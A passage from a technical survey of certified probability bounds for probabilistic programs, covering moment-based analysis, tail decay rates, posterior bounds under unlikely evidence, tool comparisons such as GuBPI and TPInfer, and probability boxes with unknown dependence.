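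In larger programs, the condition must hold at every point of a region defined by linear inequalities. Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, turns this into finitely many linear constraints on the coefficients, which linear programming solves. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan applied this approach to eleven small programs, and each took under 0.1 seconds. The limit on each change needs a separate check for every step of the program.

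Kura and colleagues used linear programming for linear templates and semidefinite programming, a more general kind of optimisation, for polynomial ones. They applied the linear method to a walk with an expected running time of about five billion steps, too long to simulate many times, and proved in under 0.02 seconds that the probability of taking 100 billion steps or more is at most about 0.05. The polynomial method was less reliable. On one integer-valued walk, the solver reported that no bound on the third moment existed, although they could verify one by hand. They suspect numerical errors. Wang and colleagues reduce the polynomial search to linear programming, and their tool bounded the same third moment by 691,520 in 0.018 seconds.

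Polar avoids templates by computing exact moments. Moosbrugger, Stankovič and colleagues (2022), in *This Is the Moment for Probabilistic Loops*, show how it derives equations that relate the moments after one round to those before it. If the walk never stops, for example, the equations are

$$\mathbb{E}[x_{n+1}] = \mathbb{E}[x_n] + \tfrac12, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_{n+1}^2] = \mathbb{E}[x_n^2] + \mathbb{E}[x_n] + 1 .$$

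Their solution gives a mean of n/2 and a variance of 3n/4 after n steps, for every n. After 500 steps the variance is 375, and Cantelli's inequality bounds the probability that the walk is still below 100 by 0.016. The formulas for all n take no longer to compute than those for a single n.

One example is Herman's protocol with three processes, in which the number of tokens should fall to 1. After n rounds, the mean number of tokens is 1 + 2 × 4⁻ⁿ. Markov's inequality bounds the probability of two or more tokens by 1/2 + 4⁻ⁿ, and using the second moment gives 1/4 + 2 × 4⁻ⁿ. The true probability, 4⁻ⁿ, approaches 0 as n grows, but the bounds approach 1/2 and 1/4 because there is always at least one token. Applying Markov's inequality to the number of extra tokens gives 2 × 4⁻ⁿ, which is only twice the true value. Subtracting a variable's smallest possible value before using the inequality can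 therefore tighten the bound.

When a variable has only finitely many possible values, enough moments determine its whole distribution. The number of tokens is between 0 and 3, so the first three moments and the requirement that the probabilities add up to 1 give four equations for four probabilities. Polar found the exact answer this way. For variables with infinitely many values, Moosbrugger and colleagues fit an approximate density to the moments. This fit is not a certified bound, and Zhou and colleagues note that such approximations usually lack error bounds.

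Moosbrugger and colleagues also compared Polar with sampling. For one variable after ten rounds, the 95% confidence interval from 1,000 samples was (5.06, 5.45), and the one from 100,000 samples was (5.50, 5.54). These intervals don't overlap, so at least one excludes the true mean. The larger sample took 246 seconds, while Polar computed the exact mean in 0.13 seconds.

Polar is guaranteed to succeed if variables in branch conditions take only finitely many values and no variable with infinitely many values depends on itself nonlinearly. The test x < 100 violates the first condition because x can fall arbitrarily far below 0. The guarantee therefore covers the walk's position after 500 steps but not its stopping time. Moosbrugger and colleagues show that without the first condition, the loops could simulate any computer program. The tool paper *Polar* (2026) describes a sound method that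 can still find exact formulas for combinations of variables in some loops that violate these conditions.

### Exact rates of decay

For some loops, algebra can determine exactly how fast the tail falls. *On the algebraic analysis of runtime distribution of probabilistic programs* (Boreale, Collodi and Pompa Di Gregorio, 2026) studies loops with one integer counter and a variable that takes finitely many values. This variable can change the probabilities of the counter's next step, so the steps need not be independent.

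Their method computes the generating function f(z), the sum of pₙzⁿ over all n, where pₙ is the probability of exactly n rounds. If f(r) is finite for some r above 1, each pₙ is at most f(r)/rⁿ. This is Chernoff's method again, since f(r) is the average of rᵀ, where T is the number of rounds. The largest useful r depends on the singularities of f, which the algorithm finds from the roots of a polynomial. For the walk from 0 to 100, f is finite up to r = 2/√3, so the tail eventually shrinks by a factor of about 0.866 per step. Diabolo's geometric bounds approached the same decay rate for this walk in reverse.

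An older general bound uses only the largest expected running time from any starting symbol. Boreale and colleagues compare it with their own bound on a loop that stops with probability 1/3 in each round. The true probability that the loop runs for more than 100 rounds is 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. The older bound is 0.68, and theirs is 4.3 × 10⁻¹⁴ with r = 1.4. A larger r would bring their bound closer to the true value. The algorithm always works for single-state loops but can fail for others. In a two-state example, the exact limit on r was impractical to compute, so they used a smaller value and still got a valid exponential bound.

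Concentration inequalities have also reached numerical error analysis, where *Probabilistic Floating-Point Round-Off Analysis via Concentration Inequalities* (2026) applies them to rounding errors.

### When the inequalities fail

A fair walk has an infinite mean running time, so neither Markov's inequality nor any higher moment gives a useful bound on its tail. Boreale and colleagues show that a fair walk's probability of stopping at exactly n steps falls only like n^(−1.5), so no exponential bound exists either. The fair walk to 100 still has a probability of about 0.08 of running for more than a million steps. Other programs have a finite mean running time but infinite higher moments, so only their lower moments are useful.

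Infinite moments can also invalidate the proof of a bound. Wang and colleagues' lower bounds on moments are sound only if sufficiently high moments of the running time are finite and the bounding functions don't grow too fast from step to step. Their tool checks the first condition by bounding those moments from above, and the second by checking that every assignment changes a variable by at most a constant.

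A rare but very large step causes a different problem. Suppose each step is +1, except that with probability one in a million the walk falls by 499,999. The mean step is still 1/2 and the mean running time is still 200. But a fall in the first 100 steps makes it impossible to arrive within 500, so the probability of a late arrival is about 0.0001. Using the old range of width 2 in Hoeffding's inequality would give a false bound of 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. With the correct width of 500,000, the bound is almost 1. Cantelli's bound is also almost 1, because the variance of the running time is now about 200 million. Markov's bound of 0.4 is the best of the three.

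Treating the rare falls separately gives a much better bound. Without a fall, the walk arrives after exactly 100 steps. The probability of any fall in those 100 steps is at most 100 times one in a million, so 0.0001 is a certified bound. The same method helps with unbounded draws, such as those from a normal distribution. An analyst can cut off the extreme values, apply Hoeffding's inequality to what remains, and add the probability that any draw exceeds the cut-off. The analyst must also recalculate the mean of the remaining draws, since cutting off values can change it.

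Ignoring dependence between draws can be worse. Suppose the program flips its coin once and repeats the resulting step forever. Each step still goes up with probability 3/4, and the mean position after 500 steps is 250. But with probability 1/4 the walk never reaches 100, and this probability is over a billion times the bound from Hoeffding's inequality. The proof fails where it replaces the average of a product with the product of the averages. Checking whether x − n/2 is a martingale would reveal the error, because after a downward step the next step is certain to be −1, so x − n/2 falls by 1.5.

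The bound can still hold when steps depend on earlier ones. If the probability of an upward step varies with the past but never drops below 3/4, then n/2 − x is a supermartingale, and the version of Azuma's inequality that uses the width still gives 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰.

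## Conditioning on unlikely evidence

When the evidence is unlikely, the normalising constant Z is small, and dividing M(U) by Z turns a small error in M(U) into a large one. Bounds that are tight enough for a plain probability can then be useless for a posterior.

### Finishing the die puzzle

In the die puzzle, where every throw up to the first 6 is even, the mass of "one throw" lies between 1/6 and 5/18 after two throws. The finished runs that agree with the evidence have total mass 2/9, and the residual mass of the unfinished runs is 1/9, so Z lies between 2/9 and 1/3. Zaiser and colleagues divide the smallest mass by the largest Z, and the largest mass by the smallest Z:

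$$\frac{1/6}{1/3} = \frac12, \qquad \frac{5/18}{2/9} = \frac54 .$$

The upper bound exceeds 1 because it combines two extremes that cannot occur together. The mass is 5/18 only if every unfinished run ends with a count of one, but Z is 2/9 only if the evidence rules out every unfinished run.

A different formula, a/(a + b), gives the posterior without the contradiction, where a is the mass of the event and b is the mass of all other runs that agree with the evidence. This quotient rises with a and falls with b. Here b lies between 1/18 and 1/6. The largest a with the smallest b gives an upper bound of 5/6, and the smallest a with the largest b gives a lower bound of 1/2. The true value, 2/3, lies between these bounds.

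These masses alone cannot give a narrower interval, because the unfinished runs could produce either extreme. If the analysis also uses the fact that a is exactly 1/6, the interval shrinks to [1/2, 3/4].

Without that fact, following more throws narrows both intervals:

| Throws followed | Residual mass | Dividing separately | Using a/(a + b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | [0.333, 3] | [0.333, 1] |
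| 2 | 0.11 | [0.5, 1.25] | [0.5, 0.834] |
| 5 | 0.0041 | [0.6585, 0.6860] | [0.6585, 0.6748] |
| 10 | 0.000017 | [0.66663, 0.66675] | [0.66663, 0.66671] |

### How small the residual mass must be

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Let A and B be the masses of the finished runs inside and outside the event, and let r be the residual mass. Then

$$\frac{A}{A+B+r} \;\le\; \frac{M(U)}{Z} \;\le\; \frac{A+r}{A+B+r} .$$

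The width of this interval is r/(A + B + r), where the denominator is the upper bound on Z. When r is much smaller than Z, the width is about r/Z. Dividing the bounds separately makes the interval wider by a factor of about 1 + p, where p is the posterior probability. That factor is almost 2 for a likely event, but the better formula barely narrows the interval for a rare harmful event, where the factor is almost 1. Under soft conditioning, the width is still about r/Z if r is the probability of the unfinished runs times the largest weight they could have.

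Suppose that the evidence has probability 10⁻⁶ and a safety requirement allows a posterior probability of harm of 10⁻⁶. Even if none of the finished runs is harmful, the upper bound is about r/Z, so r must fall to about 10⁻¹². Each round of a loop multiplies r by the probability of continuing, which gives these numbers of rounds:

| Probability of continuing | Without evidence (r = 10⁻⁶) | With evidence (r = 10⁻¹²) |
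|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 13 | 26 |
| 0.99 | 1,375 | 2,750 |

Because r shrinks geometrically here, the evidence only doubles the work. On a fair random walk that starts one step from its goal, the probability of still walking after n steps falls much more slowly, roughly as 0.8/√n, so reducing it to 10⁻¹² would take about 6 × 10²³ steps.

The lower bound on Z can be looser than the upper bound on the harmful mass. A moderate amount of unrolling often gives a lower bound of at least half the true Z, which at most doubles the upper bound on the posterior. The harmful mass is harder to bound because its upper bound must be below 10⁻¹². A supermartingale certificate can sometimes prove such a bound without following any runs, but it must bound the probability that a run is both harmful and consistent with the evidence. If it only bounds the probability of harm by 10⁻⁹, the bound on the posterior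 is 10⁻⁹/10⁻⁶ = 0.001.

### Why conditional probabilities are hard to approximate

Without evidence, about 1/ε² runs are enough to estimate a probability to within about ε, however many random draws the program makes. With evidence of probability 10⁻⁶, simple sampling needs about a million times as many runs, because it discards nearly all of them. Better algorithms can help with some programs, but probably not all. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that approximating posterior probabilities even crudely can be intractable.

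A small program shows where the difficulty comes from. Take a logical formula with n true-or-false variables. Deciding whether any assignment of values makes such a formula true is a famous NP-complete problem. The program flips a fair coin h and then n more coins, one for each variable. The evidence is that one of two things happened: h landed heads and the other coins make the formula true, or h landed tails and the other coins all landed heads. If k assignments make the formula true, then

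$$P(h = \text{heads} \mid \text{evidence}) = \frac{k/2^{n+1}}{k/2^{n+1} + 1/2^{n+1}} = \frac{k}{k+1} .$$

The posterior probability is 0 if no assignment works and at least 1/2 if one does. An algorithm that quickly produced an interval narrower than 1/2 for every such program would therefore prove that P = NP. Such programs are hard to bound because the evidence can be as unlikely as 1 in 2ⁿ⁺¹, while the posterior can be anything from 0 to nearly 1.

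A Bayesian network is a model made of random variables with specified dependencies. *Probabilistic Parameterized Polynomial Time* (2018) notes that deciding exactly whether a probability in such a network exceeds a given number is equally hard with and without evidence. But approximating the probability is harder with evidence in the parameterised setting, which measures how the work grows with a chosen quantity, such as the precision.

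*Parameterized Complexity Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022) gives a construction in which the effect of the evidence is explicit. It turns the question of whether P(h | e) exceeds q into the question of whether a randomised procedure accepts more than half the time. For q of at least 1/2, the procedure accepts with probability

$$\frac12 + \frac{P(e)}{2q}\,\bigl(P(h \mid e) - q\bigr) .$$

If the evidence has probability 10⁻⁶, q is 0.5 and the posterior is 0.6, the procedure accepts with probability 0.5000001, so the difference of 0.1 between the posterior and q shrinks to a difference of 10⁻⁷ in the acceptance probability.

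### Evidence with probability zero

The rule r/Z is undefined if Z is 0, which happens whenever a hard condition requires a continuous quantity to have one exact value. Programs avoid this by using a density, which is a probability per unit of length. If the pedestrian's step counter rounds to the nearest 0.01 km, the probability of a given reading is about 0.01 times the density at that reading. The factor 0.01 multiplies both M(U) and Z, so it cancels in M(U)/Z.

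The scale factor from the choice of units cancels only if every run makes the observation. Suppose a program flips a fair coin, observes a length after heads and observes nothing after tails. If the density of the observed length is 0.5 per centimetre, the posterior probability of heads is 0.5/(0.5 + 1) = 1/3. In metres, the density is 50 and the posterior is 50/51, or about 0.98. A tool could prove tight bounds on either number, though changing the units shouldn't change the answer. Saad lists observing in only some branches as one case where soft conditioning can disagree with statistical theory.

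In another of Saad's examples, a program draws x from a standard normal distribution and then observes that x² is exactly 4. By symmetry, x should be 2 or −2 with probability 1/2 each. But once x is known, x² is no longer random, so its likelihood is 1 if x is 2 or −2 and 0 otherwise. Almost every run therefore gets weight 0, so the normalising constant is 0. Dividing by the density of x² at 4 instead gives each value a "probability" of 2. Users often treat the observation as having a small normally distributed error, but this changes the model, so a bound for the altered program is not a bound for the original.

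Another possible remedy is to condition on a small range around the observed value and let the range shrink. The answer can depend on how the range shrinks, which is known as the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox. For example, suppose x and y are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and we condition on x = y. If we require |x − y| < ε and let ε shrink to 0, the probability that y exceeds 1/2 approaches 0.5. If we instead require |x/y − 1| < ε, the probability approaches 0.75, because this condition allows a larger gap between x and y when y is larger.

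Saad's solution defines the posterior for all possible values of a fixed observed quantity at once. Averaging these posteriors over the quantity's distribution must give back the original distribution of the runs. This definition gives the right answer for x² and leads to a version of Bayes' rule that also covers loops and branches. The work is mathematical and includes no implementation.

### Bounding both parts with polynomials

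Unrolling gives poor bounds if many runs are still unfinished when it stops. The polynomial method of Wang and colleagues, introduced with the pedestrian example in the section on continuous programs, bounds M(U) and Z without following individual paths. Its basic form applies to programs that stop with probability 1 and make one observation, with a bounded weight, at the end. Under these conditions, the loop equation has only one bounded solution, so a bounded function that passes the inductive check is an upper bound, and one that passes the reversed check is a lower bound.

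The method works as follows for the pedestrian program:

1. Replace the normal density in the final observation with a polynomial approximation. In the worked example, the error is at most 10⁻⁵ everywhere in the relevant range.
2. Divide the possible starting points into short pieces, so that each piece can have its own bound.
3. Stop any run that leaves a bounded range, here 5 km for both position and distance walked, and bound the weight that such a run could still get.
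4. Choose a template for the expected final weight, such as h = a₁ · position + a₂ · distance + a₃. For an upper bound, require that the average of h after one step is at most its present value everywhere in the range. Outside the range, h must be at least the bound from step 3.
5. Find the coefficients that make h as small as possible at the midpoint of the piece. For a lower bound, reverse the inequalities and make h as large as possible.
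6. Integrate the bounds over all the pieces and allow for the approximation error from step 1. The result is an interval for Z.

To bound M(U), the algorithm analyses the same program with an extra line that sets the weight to 0 if the result is outside U. Dividing the interval for M(U) by the interval for the normalising constant gives bounds on the posterior probability of U.

The inequalities in step 4 must hold at every point of a region, which amounts to infinitely many conditions. Two theorems about positive polynomials reduce these to finitely many constraints on the coefficients. Handelman's theorem applies when the program's updates and conditions are linear, and it leads to linear programming. Putinar's theorem also handles nonlinear programs and leads to semidefinite programming.

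The linear template is too simple, as a check by hand shows. More than 1 km from home, the next step can't end the walk. It leaves the average position unchanged and adds 0.5 km to the distance, so the average of h rises by a₂/2. A lower bound therefore needs a₂ ≥ 0. But h must also be at most 0 when the distance is 5 km, so with a₂ ≥ 0 it is at most 0 for every shorter distance too. The best linear lower bound is thus 0, which makes the upper bound on the posterior infinite. In their experiments, Wang and colleagues used polynomials of degree 10 and 60 pieces for this program.

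### Observations inside loops

If a program makes an observation in every round, Z may be infinite. In the earlier loop that stops with probability 1/2 in each round and otherwise multiplies the weight by a factor w, the runs with n further rounds contribute ½(w/2)ⁿ to Z, so Z is finite only if w is below 2. When the template is a single number h, the loop equation is

$$h = \tfrac12 + \tfrac{w}{2}\,h .$$

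For w = 1.5, the solution is 2, which is correct. For w = 3, the solution is −1, but the true constant is infinite. Since −1 passes the inductive check for an upper bound with equality, the check alone does not guarantee an upper bound when h may be negative.

Wang and colleagues therefore require the loop to stop quickly enough to compensate for the growing weights. If T is the number of steps, there must be positive constants c₁, c₂ and c₃ such that

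$$P(T > n) \le c_1 e^{-c_2 n} \ \text{ for large } n, \qquad \text{every weight} \le e^{c_3}, \qquad c_3 < c_2 .$$

No step may change a variable by more than a fixed amount. Under these conditions, a polynomial that passes the check is a valid bound, by a version of the optional stopping theorem. The exponential tail bounds from the previous section can establish the first inequality.

In the small loop, c₂ can be as large as ln 2, so the conditions hold exactly for weights below 2. In the species model described earlier, where a birth multiplies the weight by 1.1, each round uses at most 0.5 of the 10 time units. The probability of more than n rounds is at most 20ⁿ/n!, which eventually falls faster than any exponential, so the conditions would hold with any fixed factor in place of 1.1.

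The conditions can also exclude harmless programs, because they use the largest possible weight. If the small loop multiplies the weight by 10 in 1% of its continuing rounds and by 1 in the others, the constant is only 1.099. But a weight of 10 requires c₃ to be at least 2.3, well above ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

### Comparison with GuBPI

Wang and colleagues compared their method with GuBPI on eight programs with an observation at the end. Six were versions of the pedestrian program in which the step counter's error had a standard deviation of 5 km instead of 0.1 km, and four of those six also drew the steps from beta distributions. Five of the results were:

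| Program | Polynomial method | GuBPI | GuBPI's posterior bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pedestrian | 3,177 s | 5,266 s | finite |
| Pedestrian, larger error | 42 s | 648 s | finite |
| Beta-distributed steps, version 1 | 100 s | 645 s | [0, ∞] |
| Beta-distributed steps, version 2 | 228 s | 653 s | [0, ∞] |
| Parameter recursion | 37 s | 254 s | finite |

GuBPI gave the interval [0, ∞] for all four programs with beta-distributed steps because its lower bound on the normalising constant was 0. Wang and colleagues suspect that GuBPI's widening lost too much precision. Their method produced useful bounds on all four.

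On the original pedestrian program, GuBPI's upper bounds were somewhat lower for starting points within 0.7 km of home, while the polynomial method gave tighter intervals further out. Near 3 km, some of the polynomial method's upper bounds fell below zero, which is impossible for a probability. Wang and colleagues attribute this to numerical errors in the semidefinite solver.

The normalising constant also revealed a bug in GuBPI. One test program had no observations and stopped with probability 1, so its normalising constant Z had to be 1, but GuBPI's upper bound on Z was 0.6981. For one query on this program, GuBPI gave [0.5768, 0.6374], while the polynomial method gave [0.8251, 0.9351] and a simulation gave 0.9098. GuBPI had apparently left out some of the runs, and its developers fixed the bug after Wang and colleagues reported it. The same check can be run on any program that stops with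 probability 1 by removing its observations.

### Evidence about the course of a run

Sometimes the question or the evidence concerns what happens during a run, not just its final result. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* calls this problem temporal posterior inference. In one of its examples, a loop stops with probability 0.5 before each round. In a round, x switches between 0 and 1 with probability 0.6, and y then increases by 1 if x is 1. The question is how likely it is that x was 1 throughout, given that y ended above 0.

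If x starts at 1, the run must complete at least one round, and x must never switch. This has probability 0.125. The evidence has probability 0.3125, so the posterior is 0.125 / 0.3125 = 0.4.

The paper's tool, TPInfer, handles such questions by translating each property into an automaton, a machine with finitely many states that reads the run step by step. A run has the property if it visits certain states only finitely often and certain others infinitely often. TPInfer adds a counter for the visits and searches for supermartingale-style certificates that bound the probability of the counter exceeding a limit k. It does this once for the evidence alone and once for the evidence and the queried property together, and then divides. Dividing the published bounds for three of its examples gives:

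| Program | Both properties | Evidence | Quotient | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching x | [0.0946, 0.1910] | [0.2704, 0.3624] | [0.261, 0.707] | 0.40 |
| Loop that ends when x becomes 1 | [0.8657, 0.9497] | [0.9358, 0.9774] | [0.885, 1.015] | 0.93 |
| Asymmetric random walk | [0.0947, 0.2497] | [0.0196, 0.1099] | [0.862, 12.73] | 0.98 |

In the last row, the lower bound on the evidence is less than a fifth of the true value, and the upper bound on the quotient is 12.73. *Quantitative Verification of Omega-regular Properties in Probabilistic Programming* caps such results at 1, which is valid but gives no information about how high the posterior can be. Computing the bounds took 17 minutes to 8 hours per property.

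The first row is correct only for the program that starts with x = 1. The version in the paper's appendix starts x at 1 with probability 0.3 and at 0 otherwise. Its exact posterior is 0.0375/0.35625, or about 0.105, which lies outside the interval.

The paper bounds the probability that a run meets both of the automaton's visiting conditions by multiplying the bounds for the two conditions, but it doesn't show that they are independent. If two events each have probability 1/2, the product is 1/4, but the probability that both happen can be anything from 0 to 1/2. A safe upper bound is the smaller of the two upper bounds, and a safe lower bound is the sum of the two lower bounds minus 1.

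An upper bound on "at most k visits" to a state is also not an upper bound on "finitely many visits", because a run can visit the state more than k times and still visit it only finitely often. The convergence theorem avoids this problem by letting k reach the largest possible number of visits, but some loops have no such maximum.

### Reducing the cost of unlikely evidence

An analyst can often rewrite the program so that the bounds converge faster. *Reformulating Inference Problems Through Selective Conditioning* argues that although inference in Bayesian networks is hard in the worst case, an analyst can still remove unnecessary complexity from a particular problem. Its method identifies the parts of a network that slow a sampler down most and restructures them.

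The simplest way to tighten certified bounds is to make each observation as early as possible. The die program discards a run at its first odd throw, so the residual mass after n throws is (1/3)ⁿ. Suppose the program instead recorded whether any throw was odd and checked this only after a 6. The posterior would be the same, but runs with an odd throw would stay in the loop, and the residual mass would be (5/6)ⁿ. Narrowing the posterior interval to less than 0.001 would then take 46 throws instead of 8.

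The benefit is largest if the program can check rare evidence before a loop begins. When the evidence has probability 10⁻⁶, only 10⁻⁶ of the probability mass enters the loop. If the loop continues with probability 1/3, reducing the residual mass to 10⁻¹² then takes 13 rounds instead of 26. If it continues with probability 0.99, this takes 1,375 rounds instead of 2,750.

An observation can safely be moved past code that always terminates and doesn't change the values the observation tests. If the code can run forever, the move may change the posterior under Zaiser and colleagues' convention, which includes non-terminating runs in the normalising constant unless the program has already discarded them.

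Splitting a program into independent parts can remove some of the evidence. *Bayesian Separation Logic* (2025), a system for proving properties of Bayesian programs, uses the fact that the normalising constants of independent parts multiply. Suppose two independent parts each have evidence with probability 10⁻³, and the query concerns only the first. The second part's constant appears in both M(U) and Z and cancels, so the analyst can leave that part out. The residual mass then has to fall only to 10⁻⁹ for a threshold of 10⁻⁶.

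For some discrete programs, exact methods can compute Z instead of bounding it. *Weighted Automata for Exact Inference in Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2025) represents a program's distribution as an automaton whose transitions carry probabilities. Conditioning on an observation combines this automaton with another that accepts only the values consistent with the evidence, and the remaining mass is the normalising constant Z. In one example, Z is 9/40 + 1/20 = 11/40. An exact Z avoids the infinite upper bound on the posterior that results when the lower bound on Z is 0.

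Finally, it helps to bound the event and its complement together, as in the die puzzle. If the only question is whether the posterior is at most a threshold θ, the analyst doesn't need to divide at all. Rearranging the upper bound from the general rule gives the test

$$(1-\theta)\,(A + r) \;\le\; \theta B .$$

A lower bound on the complement's mass can also give a useful upper bound on the posterior in cases like the second row of the TPInfer table, where the quotient's upper end is 1.015. The complement there, the runs that meet the evidence but not the queried property, has a true mass of about 0.0625. Proving that this mass is at least 0.05 would reduce the upper bound to 0.9497/(0.9497 + 0.05), or about 0.95.

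## When the input distributions are themselves uncertain

All the bounds so far take the program's distributions as given. The running example draws x and y independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the answer of 0.02 depends on all of these assumptions. An engineer may know only roughly how large a sensor's errors get, or have no evidence that two errors are independent. In *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003) distinguish variability, which further study can't reduce, from ignorance, which it can. A single distribution describes only variability, so they account for ignorance by putting bounds on the distribution itself. An analysis must then produce an interval that holds for every distribution within those bounds.

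### Probability boxes

A distribution function F(z) gives the probability that a quantity is at most z. A probability box, or p-box, is the set of all distributions whose F lies between a given lower function and a given upper function at every z.

Suppose x is uniform between 0 and b, and we know only that b lies between 1 and 1.1. For z between 0 and 1, the probability F(z) that x is at most z is z/b, which lies between z/1.1 and z. For example, the probability that x is at most 0.55 is between 0.5 and 0.55. If y has the same bounds on its distribution and the draws are independent, the probability that x + y ≥ 1.8 lies between 0.02 and 0.067, so a 10% uncertainty in b makes the upper bound more than three times the lower one.

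The box also contains distributions that aren't uniform, since any nondecreasing curve between the two functions belongs to it. A uniform draw between 0 and b lands between 0.5 and 0.6 with probability 0.09 to 0.1, but distributions in the box can give that interval any probability from 0.045 to 0.146.

Boxes can also come from measurements. Kolmogorov–Smirnov limits enclose the whole distribution function with a chosen confidence. With 100 measurements and 95% confidence, they extend about 0.136 above and below the observed function. Any bound computed from such a box holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty. It is also useless for rare events, because the upper bound on a tail probability can't fall below 0.136 unless the engineer knows a hard limit on the values.

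### Intervals that carry probability

Computers handle p-boxes most easily as Dempster–Shafer structures, which are lists of intervals with probability masses that add up to 1. A mass of 0.1 on [0.3, 0.5] means that with probability 0.1 the value lies somewhere in that interval, with no information about where.

The belief in an event is the total mass of the intervals that lie wholly inside it, and is a lower bound on the event's probability. The plausibility is the total mass of the intervals that overlap the event, and is an upper bound. These are the same two sums as for the grid of squares in the section on program paths, except that the intervals here may overlap each other.

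To turn a structure into a p-box, we set the upper function at each z to the total mass of the intervals whose left end is at most z, and the lower function to the total mass of those whose right end is at most z. To turn a p-box into a structure, we divide the probability scale from 0 to 1 into equal levels. With ten levels, the level from p to p + 0.1 becomes an interval of mass 0.1 that starts where the upper function reaches p and ends where the lower function reaches p + 0.1. For the box of x above, this gives [0, 0.11], [0.1, 0.22] and so on up to [0.9, 1.1].

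Converting a structure to a box can lose information. Ferson and colleagues give two structures with the same box. One puts mass 0.5 on each of [1, 3] and [2, 4], and the other puts 0.5 on each of [1, 4] and [2, 3]. The belief that the value lies between 2 and 3 is 0 for the first structure and 0.5 for the second, but the box gives a lower bound of 0 for both.

If x and y are independent, each pair of their intervals gives one interval for the sum, found by adding the lower ends, adding the upper ends, and multiplying the masses. With ten equal intervals each for x and y between 0 and 1, this gives bounds of [0.01, 0.06] on the probability that x + y ≥ 1.8, the same as the earlier grid. With the ten overlapping intervals of the wider box, the bounds are [0.01, 0.1]. Each addition multiplies the number of intervals, so tools merge some after each step, which keeps the bounds valid but widens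 them.

### Two safeguards and unknown dependence

Multiplying masses is valid only for independent draws. Without independence, the Fréchet bounds apply, which also gave the safe limits for TPInfer in the previous section. For two events A and B with probabilities p and q, they are

$$\max(0,\; p + q - 1) \;\le\; P(A \text{ and } B) \;\le\; \min(p, q).$$

Suppose that two safeguards each fail with probability 10⁻⁵, and that harm occurs only if both fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of harm is 10⁻¹⁰. Without an assumption about dependence, we can prove only that it lies between 0 and 10⁻⁵. The second safeguard therefore doesn't lower the certified upper bound, and neither would eight more with the same failure probability. A safety case that must show the probability of harm is below one in a million thus requires a claim about dependence.

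Meeting this threshold does not require full independence. The probability of harm is 10⁻⁵ times the probability that one safeguard fails given that the other has failed, so it is enough to show that this conditional probability is at most 0.1. But if a power cut disables both safeguards with probability 10⁻⁷, harm is a thousand times more likely than under independence, even though the power cut accounts for only 1% of each safeguard's failures.

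Dependence between the failures hardly matters if either one alone causes harm. The probability of harm is then 1.99999 × 10⁻⁵ if the failures are independent and at most 2 × 10⁻⁵ if we don't assume independence.

The same reasoning gives bounds for sums. Split 1.8 into any two numbers a and b. If x + y is at least 1.8, then x ≥ a or y ≥ b, so

$$P(x + y \ge 1.8) \;\le\; P(x \ge a) + P(y \ge b).$$

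The smallest right-hand side over all splits is the Makarov bound, the tightest upper bound possible when only the two distributions are known. For uniform draws between 0 and 1, the split 0.9 + 0.9 gives 0.2, ten times the probability for independent draws. The bound is reached when y equals 1.8 − x for x at least 0.8, and y equals x otherwise. Both draws are still uniform, and their sum is at least 1.8 with probability exactly 0.2. If instead y always equals 1 − x, the sum is always 1 and the probability is 0.

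If y always equals x, the probability is 0.1, which is half the worst case of 0.2. An analyst who treated independence and perfect correlation as the two extremes would therefore underestimate the maximum risk. The bound would also be 0.2 if we knew only that y lies between 0 and 1, because y could then always be 1.

| Upper end of each draw's range | Independent draws | Unknown dependence |
|---|---|---|
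| Exactly 1 | 0.02 | [0, 0.2] |
| Anywhere from 1 to 1.1 | [0.02, 0.067] | [0, 0.364] |

For Dempster–Shafer structures, *A generalization of p-boxes to affine arithmetic* (Bouissou, Goubault and colleagues, 2011) computes the bounds by linear programming. The unknowns are the masses of the pairs of intervals. For each interval of x, the masses of its pairs must add up to that interval's mass, and likewise for y. The solver maximizes the total mass of the pairs that overlap the event. In the running example, this gives an upper bound of 0.3 with ten intervals per draw and 0.21 with a hundred.

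### Partly known dependence

An analyst often has partial information about the dependence between x and y. A copula C describes this dependence separately from the two distributions. C(u, v) is the probability that x falls in the lowest fraction u of its distribution and y falls in the lowest fraction v of its own. For independent draws, C(u, v) = uv. The probability that both x and y fall in their top tenths is C(0.9, 0.9) − 0.8, which is 0.01 under independence and between 0 and 0.1 if the dependence is unknown. If the analyst can show that C(0.9, 0.9) lies between 0.81 and 0.85, the range narrows to 0.01 to 0.05.

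*Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) uses such bounds on the copula and also lets the mass of each interval be uncertain. For instance, if three masses lie in [0.1, 0.3], [0.2, 0.4] and [0.5, 0.9], the last can be at most 0.7, since the other two sum to at least 0.3. The paper shows how to carry both kinds of uncertainty through a neural network, so that the final bounds hold for every compatible combination of distributions and dependence. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of units per layer, and the paper leaves an implementation to future work.

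### Repeated variables and long computations

Even if all of a program's draws are independent, its intermediate results usually aren't. Suppose the running example computes s = x + y and later s − y, which is simply x. The probability that this is at least 0.9 is 0.1. An analysis that stores only the distributions of s and y has to treat their dependence as unknown, which gives a Makarov upper bound of 0.595. If it assumed they were independent, it would report 0.221 as exact, which is wrong. This is the repeated-variable problem of interval arithmetic, but here it affects the probabilities as well as the ranges.

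The guaranteed bounds can become much looser over many steps. Bouissou and colleagues analysed a digital filter that computes each output from the two previous outputs and the three latest inputs, where the inputs are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. In simulations, the output after 15 steps stayed within ±3.25, but the guaranteed bounds from standard arithmetic on Dempster–Shafer structures were ±233,000.

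Their remedy is to write each variable as an affine form, a constant plus multiples of shared random symbols. In the example above, x is 0.5 + 0.5ε₁ and y is 0.5 + 0.5ε₂, where ε₁ and ε₂ lie between −1 and 1. Then s is 1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, and subtracting y leaves exactly x. Each symbol has its own Dempster–Shafer structure, and the tool combines the structures only at the end, when it needs the distribution of a particular variable. For the filter, the average width of the output's intervals, weighted by mass, was:

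| Steps | Standard arithmetic | Time | Affine forms | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11,185 | 30 s | 1.218 | 0.5 s |
| 20 | 1.82 × 10⁷ | 56 s | 0.504 | 1.1 s |
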